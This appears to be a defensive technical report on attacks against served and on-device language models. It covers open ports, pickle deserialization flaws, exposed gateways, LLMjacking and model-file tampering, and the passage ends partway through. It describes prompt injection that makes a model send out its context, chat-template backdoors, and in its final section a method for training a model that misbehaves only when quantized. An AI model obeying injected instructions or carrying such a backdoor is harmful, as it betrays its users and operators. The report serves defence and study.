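# Security Threats to Language Models on Servers and on Devices

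## How a language model is served or shipped, and who can attack it

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes a piece of text and produces a likely continuation. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine the function's output. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Most people use language models over a network. A company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that outside programs may send. With an on-device model, the weights are stored on the user's own phone, computer or other equipment, and the model runs there.

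The main security difference between a server and a phone is who shares the machine and who has access to the model's weight file. A server handles text from thousands of strangers at once, but they can't enter the building where the weight file is stored. A phone handles one person's text, and that person has the weight file. Better training doesn't remove either exposure, because they have little to do with how the model answers.

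### A request on a shared server

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an e-mail. The application joins the developer's system prompt (standing instructions for the model), the user's request and the text of the e-mail into one sequence, and sends it over an encrypted connection to the model provider's gateway. The gateway checks who is calling, enforces rate limits and content policies, and bills the caller by the token, the unit of text a model handles, which can be anything from a single character to a whole word.

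The inference engine runs behind the gateway, where it loads the weights and turns requests into answers. vLLM and SGLang are common engines on servers; llama.cpp is common on personal machines. An engine may be able to authenticate callers itself, but vLLM's *Security* page tells operators not to rely on this because the key check covers only part of what the engine exposes. It recommends putting a filtering proxy in front of the engine.

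Gordic's *Inside vLLM* follows a request through the vLLM engine as its code stood in August 2025. The engine splits the text into tokens and places the request in a waiting queue, from which a scheduler picks the requests for the next pass through the model. The first stage, called prefill, processes the whole prompt, which may take several passes if the prompt is long, and produces the first token of the answer. Each later pass, called decode, processes only the newest token and normally adds one more.

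Decode doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens because the engine keeps their intermediate results in memory, in the KV cache, named after the "key" and "value" vectors it holds. vLLM allocates this memory in blocks of 16 tokens. For each layer, a block takes 2 × 16 × (number of key-value heads) × (size of a head) × (bytes per number) bytes. With 8 key-value heads of size 128 and two bytes per number, that is 65,536 bytes. A model with 32 layers therefore needs about 2 MB per block and roughly half a gigabyte for a prompt of 4,000 tokens.

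Filling the cache takes time, and many prompts begin with the same text, such as a system prompt. vLLM therefore computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each full block together with the previous block's hash. When a later prompt starts with matching blocks, the engine reuses the stored results and processes only the rest. This prefix caching is on by default. It shortens the time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer, by enough for a customer to notice. If several customers share the cache, one can learn a little about what another has sent by measuring this delay. The delay is an example of a side channel, a by-product of computation, such as timing, message size or power use, that leaks information.

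Customers whose requests run on the same server are its tenants. Their requests share a cache and are also processed together in batches. After each pass, the engine drops finished requests and admits new ones, which is called continuous batching. vLLM lays the tokens of all current requests end to end in one long sequence and uses position indices and attention masks to restrict each request to its own text. Keeping tenants apart therefore depends on correct bookkeeping inside one program, and that bookkeeping sometimes fails. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent vLLM and SGLang overlapping streams of valid requests that any API customer could send. In one failure, a request picked up stale cache entries from another, and its answer stated a value from that other request without hedging.

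The server usually streams the answer to the user one token or a few at a time. Encryption hides the words in transit, but not the size or timing of each packet. After sending the last token, the engine returns the request's cache blocks to the shared pool for the next tenant to use.

### The same request on a phone or in a browser

A model must be small to run on a phone, which mostly means quantizing it, or storing each weight with fewer bits. *Llamas on the Web* (Levine, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form that llama.cpp uses. A weight x becomes the whole number q = round((x − μ) / s), where s is a scaling factor for a whole block of weights and μ is an optional offset. The engine later recovers an approximate weight as s·q + μ. If s is 0.1 and there is no offset, a weight of 0.234 is stored as 2 and recovered as 0.2, so the file is smaller but the weights are less accurate.

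A model with 3 billion parameters (weights) stored at 4 bits each takes up 12 billion bits, or about 1.5 GB, compared with 6 GB at 16 bits per weight. A real file is somewhat larger because it also stores scaling factors. One 16-bit factor for every 32 weights raises the average to 4.5 bits per weight and the file size to about 1.7 GB. This size is realistic for current phones. Apple's third generation of models, from 2026, includes a 3-billion-parameter model for devices and a 20-billion-parameter one that stays in flash storage and activates only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. Apple (2025) trained an earlier model of about 3 billion parameters for 2-bit weights, which take half the space of 4-bit weights. Small files are also easier to steal, since an attacker can transfer 1.5 GB over a 100-megabit-per-second connection in two minutes.

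On the phone, the request to summarise an e-mail does not pass through a gateway or share a server with other users' requests. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a systematization of research on mobile AI security, describes four layers on the device. Input-handling code converts the e-mail into the format the model requires. The model file contains the weights and the structure of the computation. A local runtime, the phone's counterpart of the server's inference engine, loads the file and distributes the work among the processor, the graphics chip and any AI accelerator. The hardware, the lowest layer, determines which other programs can read the memory used for this work.

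It matters who put the model file on the device. An app developer can bundle a model with the app. On Android, the weights then come in an "AI pack", which is delivered with the app or downloaded later into the app's own storage. Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)* documentation limits a pack to a compressed download of 1.5 GB, so the example model is right at the limit. The pack updates with the app, so the developer has to replace a faulty model.

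The operating system can also manage one model for many apps. Android apps reach Google's Gemini Nano through a system service, AICore. According to Google's *Gemini Nano* page, AICore handles distribution and updates, isolates each request, keeps no record of inputs or outputs after processing, and has no direct internet access. The same page describes a hybrid setup in which an app sends a request to a cloud model when the phone cannot handle it. Users of such an app may face attackers who target the device and attackers who target the server.

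Browsers have begun to do the same job. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome downloads a variant of Gemini Nano when a page first calls one of the built-in AI functions. It chooses the variant, for example between 2 and 4 billion parameters, based on the speed of the graphics chip. It later replaces the model with newer versions, and deletes it when disk space runs low. *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, from the security vendor TrendAI, reports that any HTTPS website can then run the 4.27 GB model with no consent prompt, usage indicator or rate limit. On macOS 27, any script can call the system's model with a short terminal command, according to Simon's *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (2026). A website that calls Chrome's model uses the visitor's computing time and gets answers back, but the interface does not give it access to the weights.

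Finally, a web page can supply its own model. Levine and colleagues adapted llama.cpp to run in the browser on the graphics chip. *The Web-CLI* (2026) describes a chat application of this type whose weights range from about 1 GB to more than 8 GB. Once the browser has cached them, the application works offline.

### What is worth attacking

The weights are usually the provider's most valuable asset. Model extraction means obtaining a model's weights, structure or abilities without permission, either from its files or from its answers. One method is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers legitimately distill their own models, but they can also use distillation to copy the abilities of a competitor's model without access to its files.

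Users also own an asset, their text, which includes prompts, uploaded documents, past conversations and the model's replies. Computing time costs money too, and someone other than the attacker may pay for it. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of served models, points out that where a service bills by output token, the developer may have to pay for an attack that lengthens answers.

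Attackers can also target the host machine. Remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own program on someone else's machine over a network, typically exposes whatever the serving software can read, including the weights and current users' prompts. Flaws that allow this, or lesser intrusions, normally receive a CVE number, which identifies them in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. For example, NIST's *CVE-2026-48746* describes a way to use vLLM's API without the configured key, in versions from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0. The software's maintainers usually also publish an advisory, which describes the vulnerability and how to fix it.

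The last asset is the set of actions a model can take. An assistant that only summarises e-mail can at worst give a false summary. If it can also send e-mail, delete files or make purchases, anyone who steers the model can use those permissions.

Zhou and colleagues give a longer list that also includes system prompts, training data and the model's adherence to its own policies. They found that research is spread very unevenly across these goals. Of the 120 studies they included, 44.2% concern the model's behaviour, while a combined 13.3% concern the service's integrity, its availability and cost, or its accountability. The true imbalance is probably greater, because they included only a representative sample of the work on behaviour.

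### The attackers, by what they can reach

An API customer can send text and read answers, sometimes with the probabilities of individual tokens. A fellow tenant is a customer whose requests share an engine with the victim's, so the tenant can measure how long the engine takes to respond. A network observer, such as the operator of a public Wi-Fi network, sees encrypted packets in transit.

Someone who writes content that the model reads may never contact the service. In the example, the sender of the e-mail has written part of the model's input. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the e-mail rank differently in authority, but they reach the model as tokens in one sequence, and Zhou and colleagues observe that nothing in current models enforces this ranking. Prompt injection exploits this lack of enforcement with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.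 The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content that the model was asked to read, such as the e-mail.

A supplier of a model file can attack before anyone sends a request, by altering the weights or hiding a program in the file. The program runs if the loading software uses an unsafe form of deserialization (rebuilding program objects from received bytes). An insider works for the provider or has an employee's access. On a phone, the attacker can also be a malicious app or the device's owner. The operating system tries to keep malicious apps away from other apps' data, but it can hardly keep the owner away from anything on the device permanently.

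For the 1.5 GB model of the example, these attackers have the following reach.

| Attacker | Model on a provider's server | Model on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| API customer | Sends prompts, reads answers | No remote access; local apps or websites may be able to send prompts |
| Fellow tenant | Shares the engine, cache and batches with the victim | None; other apps that call a system-managed model come closest |
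| Network observer | Sees the size and timing of encrypted packets | Sees the model download, but no inference traffic unless the app falls back to the cloud |
| Author of content | Reaches the model through e-mails, web pages and documents | The same |
| Supplier of a model file | Can tamper with the file before the provider loads it | Can tamper with the file before the developer ships it |
| Insider | May reach weights, prompts and answers | Can tamper with a release or update; does not see prompts that stay on the phone |
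| Malicious app | Only as an API customer, or with a stolen key | May call a shared model; needs a further flaw to read another app's files |
| Owner of the device | Only as an API customer | Can copy or alter the file and watch it run |

The same attacker can fit more than one of the eight rows, and one application can face several attackers. Zhou and colleagues describe an example in which an application calls a commercial model through a reseller. Instructions on a web page make the model send its context to an attacker, another tenant recovers the system prompt from cache timing, and the reseller swaps in a cheaper model and overcounts the tokens. A defence that stops one of these attacks does not stop the others.

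The insider and the owner of the phone are also hard to defend against because they may control the machine itself, including its operating system. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to keep code and data hidden even from the operating system. Many TEEs can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running inside. On a server, a TEE is usually meant to hide customers' text from the provider, but Zhou and colleagues note that a customer can neither switch on a TEE nor verify its attestation unless the provider allows it.

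On phones, a TEE may protect the vendor's weights from the owner or the owner's data from hostile software, and a design that does one need not do the other. Ang and Jiang (2026) announced a protected virtual machine for Android's AI workloads in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*. Google's stated aim is to protect the owner's privacy by keeping personal data isolated even if the main operating system is fully compromised.

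### When access to the file is not enough

Huang and colleagues divide the attackers of mobile AI into three types. An input-level adversary controls the data that the model receives, but not the model file or the software that runs it. A model-level adversary can copy or change the model file. An execution-level adversary observes or interferes with the model as it loads and runs, for example by reading memory or measuring power use. The sender of the e-mail is an input-level adversary. The phone's owner can be a model-level adversary and, with debugging tools, an execution-level one.

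They say model-level attacks are often more practical, since every installation puts the model file on a machine that an attacker may own. Execution-level attacks are practical on the attacker's own device but much harder on someone else's running phone. They consider input-level attacks less practical because the user normally decides what the model sees.

On their account, having the model file is not enough to make an attack work. The file may use custom encryption or an unfamiliar format. Mobile formats also generally support only running a model, not the calculations attackers use to find which small change to an input or a weight will have the desired effect. In one attack that Huang and colleagues review, researchers used public models to build close imitations of the models in Android apps, then used the imitations to craft misleading inputs that worked on 38 of 53 apps. To harm a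 user of one of those apps, an attacker would still have to get such an input into that user's model. Similarly, an owner who rewrites the weights on one phone changes only that phone's behaviour, and other people are at risk only if they install the altered copy.

The low rating for input-level attacks is less convincing for language models. Most of the research behind it concerns image classifiers, where the user chooses the input by pointing the camera. An assistant that reads e-mail and web pages routinely takes much of its input from strangers, and Huang and colleagues themselves name prompt injection as a challenge that work on vision models does not cover. Research on defences also lags behind research on input-level attacks. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 publications from 2019 to 2025. About a third of the attack papers studied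 adversarial inputs, but none of the defence papers addressed them; half of the proposed defences dealt with the theft of intellectual property.

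## Keeping strangers out of the serving software

Outsiders should be able to reach a shared server only through its gateway. The inference engine behind the gateway often opens other network ports for administrators and for traffic between its parts, and many of these accept messages from anyone who can connect. An attacker who reaches one may be able to run programs on the server or copy the weights without sending the model a prompt.

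### Closing the ports

The operator's first step is to list every port where the machine accepts connections and the address each one listens on. A program listening on 127.0.0.1 (localhost) accepts connections only from its own machine, while one listening on 0.0.0.0 accepts them from every network the machine belongs to. The list usually includes more than the public API. SGLang's API uses port 30000 by default, and its image-generation feature opens a second port one number higher, according to the cloud-security company Orca Security. LMCache, a cache server that several engines can share, uses port 5555. The llama.cpp component that splits a model across several machines uses port 50052.

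Configuration files can mislead an operator about whether strangers can reach a server. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, listens only on localhost after installation, and its local API requires no login. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, points out that the Docker command in Ollama's instructions opens the port to other machines. The Linux firewall tool ufw doesn't block this access, because Docker routes the traffic around it. The reliable check is to try the port from a different network, such as a phone's hotspot. A timeout proves little until the operator has also tried IPv6, other ports, domain names and tunnels, and has checked for forgotten rented servers that were set up for testing.

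Any port that must stay reachable needs a login. Operators usually use a reverse proxy, like the one vLLM's developers recommend, that checks who is calling and forwards only the few paths customers need. Copying a sample configuration may not be enough, because the proxy example in Ollama's documentation forwards requests without checking who sent them.

The engine's parts should communicate over localhost. When they run on several machines, they need a private network with as few other machines on it as possible, which takes money and planning. A firewall around a large shared cluster protects them less well. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports a warning from JFrog, the company that found the flaw, that any host still able to open a connection can run code.

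The operator should then switch off features nobody uses, such as debugging tools and endpoints (addresses within the API) for replacing weights while the server runs. Finally, the engine should run under an ordinary user account instead of root, the administrator account with full control of the machine. It should hold only the credentials it needs and make outgoing connections only to approved network addresses. An intruder who takes over the engine can still read the weights and prompts, since the engine has to read them, but these limits make it harder for the intruder to reach the rest of the company's systems.

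### Why decoding a message can run a program

Serving a large model takes several processes, often on several machines. One schedules requests, others each run part of the model, and another may hold a shared cache. Developers designed the communication between these processes for speed and assumed that only the engine's own parts would send messages. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, considers that assumption reasonable for 2023, when most people running vLLM were researchers on their own premises, but not for engines that now serve customers.

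Many engines send Python objects between processes with pickle, a Python module that turns almost any object into bytes without the developer having to define a format. The bytes contain instructions for rebuilding the object, including which function to call and with what arguments. That function can be anything, including one that runs an operating-system command. Whoever sends the message can therefore choose a command, and the receiving program runs it while decoding, before it can check the finished object.

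Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting such attacks, first noticed this in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. The program received messages through the ZeroMQ messaging library without authentication and unpickled whatever arrived. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* reports that the researchers then found nearly the same code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied files between projects, sometimes line by line. SGLang's vulnerable file began with a comment that its authors had adapted it from vLLM. Oligo published its findings in November 2025, as The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) reported.

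The projects fixed the flaw in different ways. Meta switched to JSON and Modular to MessagePack, formats that carry data without instructions to call functions. Nvidia added an HMAC, a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute. This protects the software only while the key stays secret. vLLM replaced the affected version of its engine with a newer one. Oligo judged SGLang's fixes incomplete.

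Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet by searching for the library's handshake. Some clearly belonged to working inference servers. The total is a poor estimate of how many were vulnerable, though, because many other programs use ZeroMQ and the handshake doesn't show whether a program uses pickle.

Orca's audit in early 2026 confirmed the doubts about SGLang. The extra port for image generation listened on every interface and unpickled each message it received. SGLang had a setting for the address, but the code ignored it, so the port was open even when an operator had chosen localhost. Orca found the same flaw in a feature that runs the encoder separately from the scheduler, and counted more than 20 places where the codebase unpickles data. Both flaws scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, but they affected only deployments that had enabled these features, not default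 text-only servers.

A CERT/CC researcher proposed a two-part patch for these flaws, but only the part that moved the port to localhost would have kept remote attackers out. The other part decoded messages as MessagePack and fell back to pickle if that failed, so that older components would keep working. A malicious pickle message would fail to decode as MessagePack and so would still reach pickle.

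INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) describes the same pattern in SGLang's backup system for models split across machines, and OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) describes it in another engine, KTransformers. LMCache's server unpickled one type of message while reading its arguments, before checking the message's type. LMCache listens on localhost by default, but the project's example for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, opened the port on every network interface. Its official containers (packaged copies of the program) also ran it as root. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), version 0.5.6 fixed all three problems by accepting only a fixed list of data types, using localhost in the examples and running the containers under an ordinary account.

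Closing the internal port to incoming traffic would not have been enough to protect LMDeploy, another engine. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-76850* (2026), a caller could name the address of a supposed partner server in a web request, and LMDeploy would connect to that address and unpickle the reply. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* notes that LMDeploy checked the message's type only after decoding it. Operators of affected versions (0.9.2 up to but not including 0.16.0) have to block the endpoint that sets up these connections or restrict where the engine may connect.

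### The six SGLang flaws of July 2026

On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published advisory VU#281278 on six more vulnerabilities in SGLang. An attacker can exploit most of them without logging in, and no patch existed at the time.

| Flaw | What an attacker can do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-15969 | Run commands through the endpoint that loads adapters (small sets of add-on weights), because its filter for dangerous pickle content is incomplete | Access to the endpoint |
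| CVE-2026-15971 | Escape a sandbox and run code through inference requests | The operator has switched on an optional debugging feature, the "dumper", and given it a port |
| CVE-2026-15974 | Make the server read its own files or fetch internal addresses by giving them as the location of an image | Access to the multimodal generation endpoint |
| CVE-2026-15976 | Run code hidden in a weight file, because loading falls back to an unsafe mode | The server updates its weights from a malicious repository |
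| CVE-2026-15977 | Read API keys and details of the encryption key file from the server-information endpoint | The operator has set only the administrator's key |
| CVE-2026-15978 | Make the server send out all of the model's weights | The operator has set no API keys |

CVE-2026-15978 lets a stranger copy the weights without running any code on the server. SGLang uses NCCL, Nvidia's library for moving data between graphics chips, to copy weights quickly between machines in a cluster. A stranger could call one endpoint to set up the broadcast and a second to start the transfer. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 140 GB, which takes about 19 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second.

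Setting a key closes that route, but setting only the administrator's key leaves the server exposed to CVE-2026-15977, a flaw that makes it return API keys to anyone who requests its configuration. An operator therefore needs to set both keys. A proxy that blocks these endpoints is safer still, because it doesn't depend on how SGLang combines its settings.

The image flaw is a case of server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address the attacker chooses. The server normally downloads images from links that users send. If nothing checks the links, a user can send one that points inside the provider's network, where other machines accept the request because it comes from within the network. A common target is the metadata service, an internal address from which a cloud machine can obtain its own credentials. Operators can refuse internal addresses, allow only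 named domains or require users to upload images directly, though this makes the service somewhat less convenient.

CVE-2026-15969 shows that filtering pickle is hard. A list of forbidden functions has to include every dangerous one, and SGLang's did not. LMCache's list of permitted types is easier to get right because anything the developers forget is blocked. SGLang's maintainers had begun replacing pickle with MessagePack, but the SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC setting still kept pickle on by default. CERT/CC advises operators to set it to false, disable unused endpoints and keep the service off untrusted networks.

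### Memory errors and exhausted memory

An engine that doesn't use pickle can still be unsafe. llama.cpp is written in C and C++, where the developer must make sure that the program writes only to memory set aside for the purpose. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) describes a flaw in llama.cpp's RPC server, which lets several machines share the work of one model. A client can ask this server to copy one tensor (an array of numbers) onto another. If the destination had zero elements, the server skipped its bounds check. A client could get the addresses of the server's buffers and then direct the copy to an address outside them, which could crash the server or let the client run code. Build b12658 fixed the flaw in November 2026, and *CVE-2026-137567* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) lists no known exploitation.

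INCIBE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in the same component that also involved a zero. The server skipped all bounds checks when a tensor's buffer field was 0. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-39909* (2026) describes a third flaw, which let the server rerun a stored computation that still referred to memory it had already released. llama.cpp's own documentation calls the RPC feature "fragile and insecure" and warns against running it on an open network. The three flaws give operators good reason to follow that warning. People who run llama.cpp on a single machine and never start the RPC server are not vulnerable to these flaws, but they may still be exposed to flaws elsewhere in the program. Underhill's *DEF CON 34* (2026) reports that researchers presented ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026.

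Some attackers only want to stop the service. A small image file can unpack into an enormous picture. At three bytes per pixel, an image of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels needs 7.5 GB of memory. Image libraries therefore set a maximum number of pixels. In vLLM, the code that prepares images for the Nemotron-VL models changed this limit for the whole program, and a caller without a login could then use up the server's memory with crafted input. Ferris notes that such an outage is worse than its severity score of 7.5 suggests, since servers with graphics chips are expensive and slow to restart. Version 0.25.0 fixes this flaw. Until operators can install it, they can restrict who may send images.

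Text can have the same effect. Faisal also reports that a bug in how llama.cpp handles grammars, the rules that force an answer into a given format, let callers hang the server and fill its memory. OffSeq's *InternLM LMDeploy 0.9.0 through 0.18.0* (2026) reports that an LMDeploy endpoint for warming up connections let strangers exhaust the server's memory. A login keeps strangers away from such endpoints, but a paying customer can still send a request that uses too much memory or time, so each request also needs its own limits on size, memory and time.

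### The gateway as a target

The gateway that protects the engines can also have flaws, and a break-in there may expose more than a break-in to an engine. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that connects applications to more than 100 model providers. It can store a company's API key for each provider, and every prompt and answer passes through it.

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports on a scan by the security company Wiz of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. The researchers took the addresses from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, in February 2026. Of the gateways scanned, 294 (9.6%) accepted the example administrator key from LiteLLM's setup guide. In 191 of these, the operator had set no key, so the gateway would have accepted any key (*Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways*, The Hacker News, 2026). The other 103 still used the example. Setting this administrator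 key, which LiteLLM calls the master key, also turns on authentication. Before version 1.82.0-stable, a gateway without one gave every caller full administrator rights.

Wiz then used those rights to run commands as root inside the gateway's container, through a LiteLLM feature that lets administrators add Python code to screen requests. Administrators can also create a route to any address, so the researchers created one to the metadata service and obtained the machine's cloud credentials. LiteLLM's maintainers rate the code-execution flaw at only 2.1 out of 10 because it requires an administrator's account, and their security policy excludes attacks that depend on a missing master key. That rating is fair for a gateway with a secret key, but anyone on the internet could act as administrator on the 294 gateways in the scan.

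A secret master key didn't protect against another flaw, CVE-2026-59822. LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and this feature accepted both LiteLLM's own keys and login tokens for services such as GitHub. If a token wasn't a valid LiteLLM key, the code treated it as a token for another service and opened a session anyway, so any string worked. The intruder could then use any tools the operator had made available to all users. Wiz saw attackers exploit this flaw on its honeypots, which are decoy servers that record what visitors do.

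Authentication also doesn't control what each user may do. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) describes two flaws that Check Point researchers found in the LiteLLM gateway. A missing permission check let ordinary account holders change the gateway's configuration, which could let them run code. The other flaw let an attacker redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and obtain the provider keys. Version 1.83.9 fixes both. Check Point advises companies to test whether users with limited roles can exceed their permissions.

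### What scans and decoys can show

In the latest count of open Ollama servers, the security company Rapid7 scanned the internet on 10 November 2026 and found 7,675, Cornelißen reports. Of these, 4,209 (54.8%) showed signs that strangers had accessed them. The evidence is in the list of installed models, which anyone can view on an open server. Any model that a stranger loads or creates appears on that list.

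The list contained markers with names such as "zzvitals-beacon" on 3,091 servers, and models loaded from a bare internet address on 1,817. Whoever runs that address can learn from such a download that the server accepts commands and can connect outward. On 55 servers, model names contained encoded paths to files such as password lists and cloud settings, although this doesn't prove that anyone obtained the files. Some markers dated from June, so nobody had removed them in five months.

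Rapid7 could not tell who left the markers, and some may come from researchers checking for open servers. It still advises owners to treat an entry they can't explain as a break-in. A list with no strange entries doesn't rule out a break-in, because an intruder can delete entries. On 79% of the servers, the list included a model that runs in Ollama's cloud, and if the owner had signed in, a stranger could use that account. Rapid7 sent no requests to the models, so it doesn't know how many owners had signed in or how many servers strangers used at their owners' expense.

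Decoys also distort the counts. When Wiz repeated its LiteLLM scan in August, it found more than 85,000 gateways, but most appeared to be honeypots or test systems. The February figure is therefore more useful, although it is old. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that the VPN company Mysterium counted 36,769 open AI endpoints, of which only 2% had an HTTP login. Some of the other 98% may still reject prompts from strangers, since a server can show its front page to anyone and require a key for the model.

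Exposure is probably increasing. The internet-scanning company Censys found that exposed AI infrastructure grew by 63% in nine months (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*). The same research found that the number of exposed industrial control systems grew by 4% (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*). Some of the newly exposed AI systems may be decoys.

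Honeypots record what visitors do, which a scan can't. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated badly configured LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama servers. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, or about 1,100 requests per decoy per day. Roughly three quarters of the requests only gathered information about the server, such as its model list or software version. Only about 6% of the addresses sent any request for a model to generate output. Most visitors were thus looking for usable servers, so a server may already be on somebody's list of targets even if its logs show no unusual prompts.

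### Stolen access and limits that exist only in the app

Attackers who go further often want computing power, or keys that give access to paid models. In *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, Microsoft's Gund and Maniath (2026) examined attacks on LiteLLM gateways in which intruders collected credentials, secured lasting access and mined cryptocurrency. *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that Wiz's honeypots also recorded credential theft and mining. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports Symantec's finding that attackers had automated the work with an AI agent that takes over exposed models and runs on them at the victims' expense.

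Security companies call the theft of model access LLMjacking. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for stolen credentials and fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars for victims. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports bills of more than $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in total. These are the worst cases investigators saw and don't indicate the average loss. A hard spending limit on each key caps the damage, but legitimate users lose service when the limit is reached.

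Thieves can also get access to a model through some phone apps, without needing an open server. Many Android apps send their users' questions to a cloud model that the developer pays for. The developer may limit the number, length or topics of these questions, but the phone's owner can remove any limits that the app itself enforces.

In *LM-Scout*, Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (2025) tested how often this works. They assumed an attacker who can take the app apart, change it, and read and alter its network traffic, which is realistic on the attacker's own phone. They manually tested 181 apps that use language models and bypassed at least one restriction in 127 of them (70%). They judged that three quarters of the attacks could directly cost the developer money.

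They then built a tool that explores an app, finds its connection to the model and writes a script that uses the model without the app's restrictions. It succeeded on 120 of the 2,950 apps tested, or 4%. This test was much stricter than the manual study because the tool had to produce a working script for unrestricted access without human help, whereas the manual study counted any single restriction that the researchers could bypass.

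Ibrahim and colleagues trace many of the problems to the difficulty of authenticating an app's users to the model's server. Some apps avoid this difficulty by contacting the model provider directly, but the phone's owner can then obtain any key or system prompt the app sends. A safer design routes requests through the developer's own server, which keeps the provider's key, adds the system prompt and counts each user's requests, so users can't change the limits by modifying the app. The developer has to run that server and also require some form of login, because otherwise an attacker can get a new request allowance by posing as a new user.

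## Checking that the model that runs is the one you chose

An operator can let an attacker into a server by downloading a model, even when logins and closed ports keep strangers out. Anyone can publish models on hubs such as Hugging Face, and volunteers often republish them in other formats. The operator needs to know whether loading a model file can run code, whether someone has altered the model inside it, and whether someone could alter the model after it has loaded.

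### Can loading the file run code?

PyTorch, the library most researchers use to train language models, traditionally saves weights with pickle, the Python module behind many of the server flaws in the previous section. Opening a downloaded model can therefore run a command before anyone sends a prompt. Recent versions of PyTorch accept only a short list of functions by default when loading weights, but other software can switch this restriction off, as SGLang's weight loader did in CVE-2026-15976.

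Safer formats store the weights purely as data. A safetensors file has a header with the name, shape and position of each tensor, followed by the numbers themselves. GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses, combines the weights with metadata such as the model's vocabulary. But the metadata usually includes a chat template, which is a small program.

Chat models expect their input in a fixed layout, with markers between the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's replies. The layout differs from model to model, so publishers supply a template, written in the Jinja2 language, to produce it. The engine should run the template in a sandbox, which restricts what the template can access. Without a sandbox, a template can access ordinary Python functions and use them to run commands.

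SGLang's reranking endpoint, which sorts documents by relevance to a query, renders chat templates without the sandbox. CERT/CC's *SGLang is vulnerable to remote code execution when rendering chat templates* describes this flaw, CVE-2026-5760, published on 20 April 2026. An attacker publishes a GGUF file whose template contains hidden code and a phrase that makes SGLang treat the model as a certain type of reranker. After an operator downloads and loads the file, the code does not run until a request reaches the reranking endpoint and SGLang renders the template.

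The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. CERT/CC got no reply from the maintainers, but according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*, the project merged a fix on 29 April and included it in version 0.5.11. Wiz advises operators who can't upgrade to restrict access to the endpoint and load files only from trusted sources. The second measure matters more because an ordinary customer's request can trigger the code as easily as the attacker's.

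Other projects had already made this mistake. The Hacker News lists CVE-2024-34359 in llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, and CVE-2025-61620 in vLLM, which its developers fixed in late 2025. SGLang's fix was to use the sandbox that comes with Jinja2. An operator who runs several engines has to check each one, because a fix in vLLM does not protect SGLang.

A sandboxed template still determines what text the model receives. It could add an instruction to every prompt, or only to prompts that contain a certain word, without calling a forbidden function. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes how a template can give a model a backdoor without any training. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears under a condition the attacker chooses. But a template is short enough to read and compare with the original publisher's version.

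### Has someone altered the model inside?

Nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights, so the operator has to test it. An attacker can build a model that passes tests at full precision, with 16 or 32 bits per weight, and misbehaves only when quantized. Testing the published full-precision model therefore doesn't show that a quantized copy is safe to run.

The attack works because quantization rounds many different weights to the same value. With the scaling factor of 0.1 from the earlier example, every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2. The attacker first trains the model to misbehave, which might leave one weight at 0.234. The attacker then retrains the model to behave well, but keeps this weight between 0.15 and 0.25. If it ends up at 0.16, the full-precision model uses 0.16, but the quantized copy uses 0.2, just as a quantized copy of the misbehaving model would.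 One such difference has little effect on the model's behavior, but the attacker can adjust a billion weights together.

With a scaling factor s, a weight that rounds to ŵ can move anywhere between ŵ − s/2 and ŵ + s/2 and still round to ŵ. After each retraining step, the attacker moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest edge.

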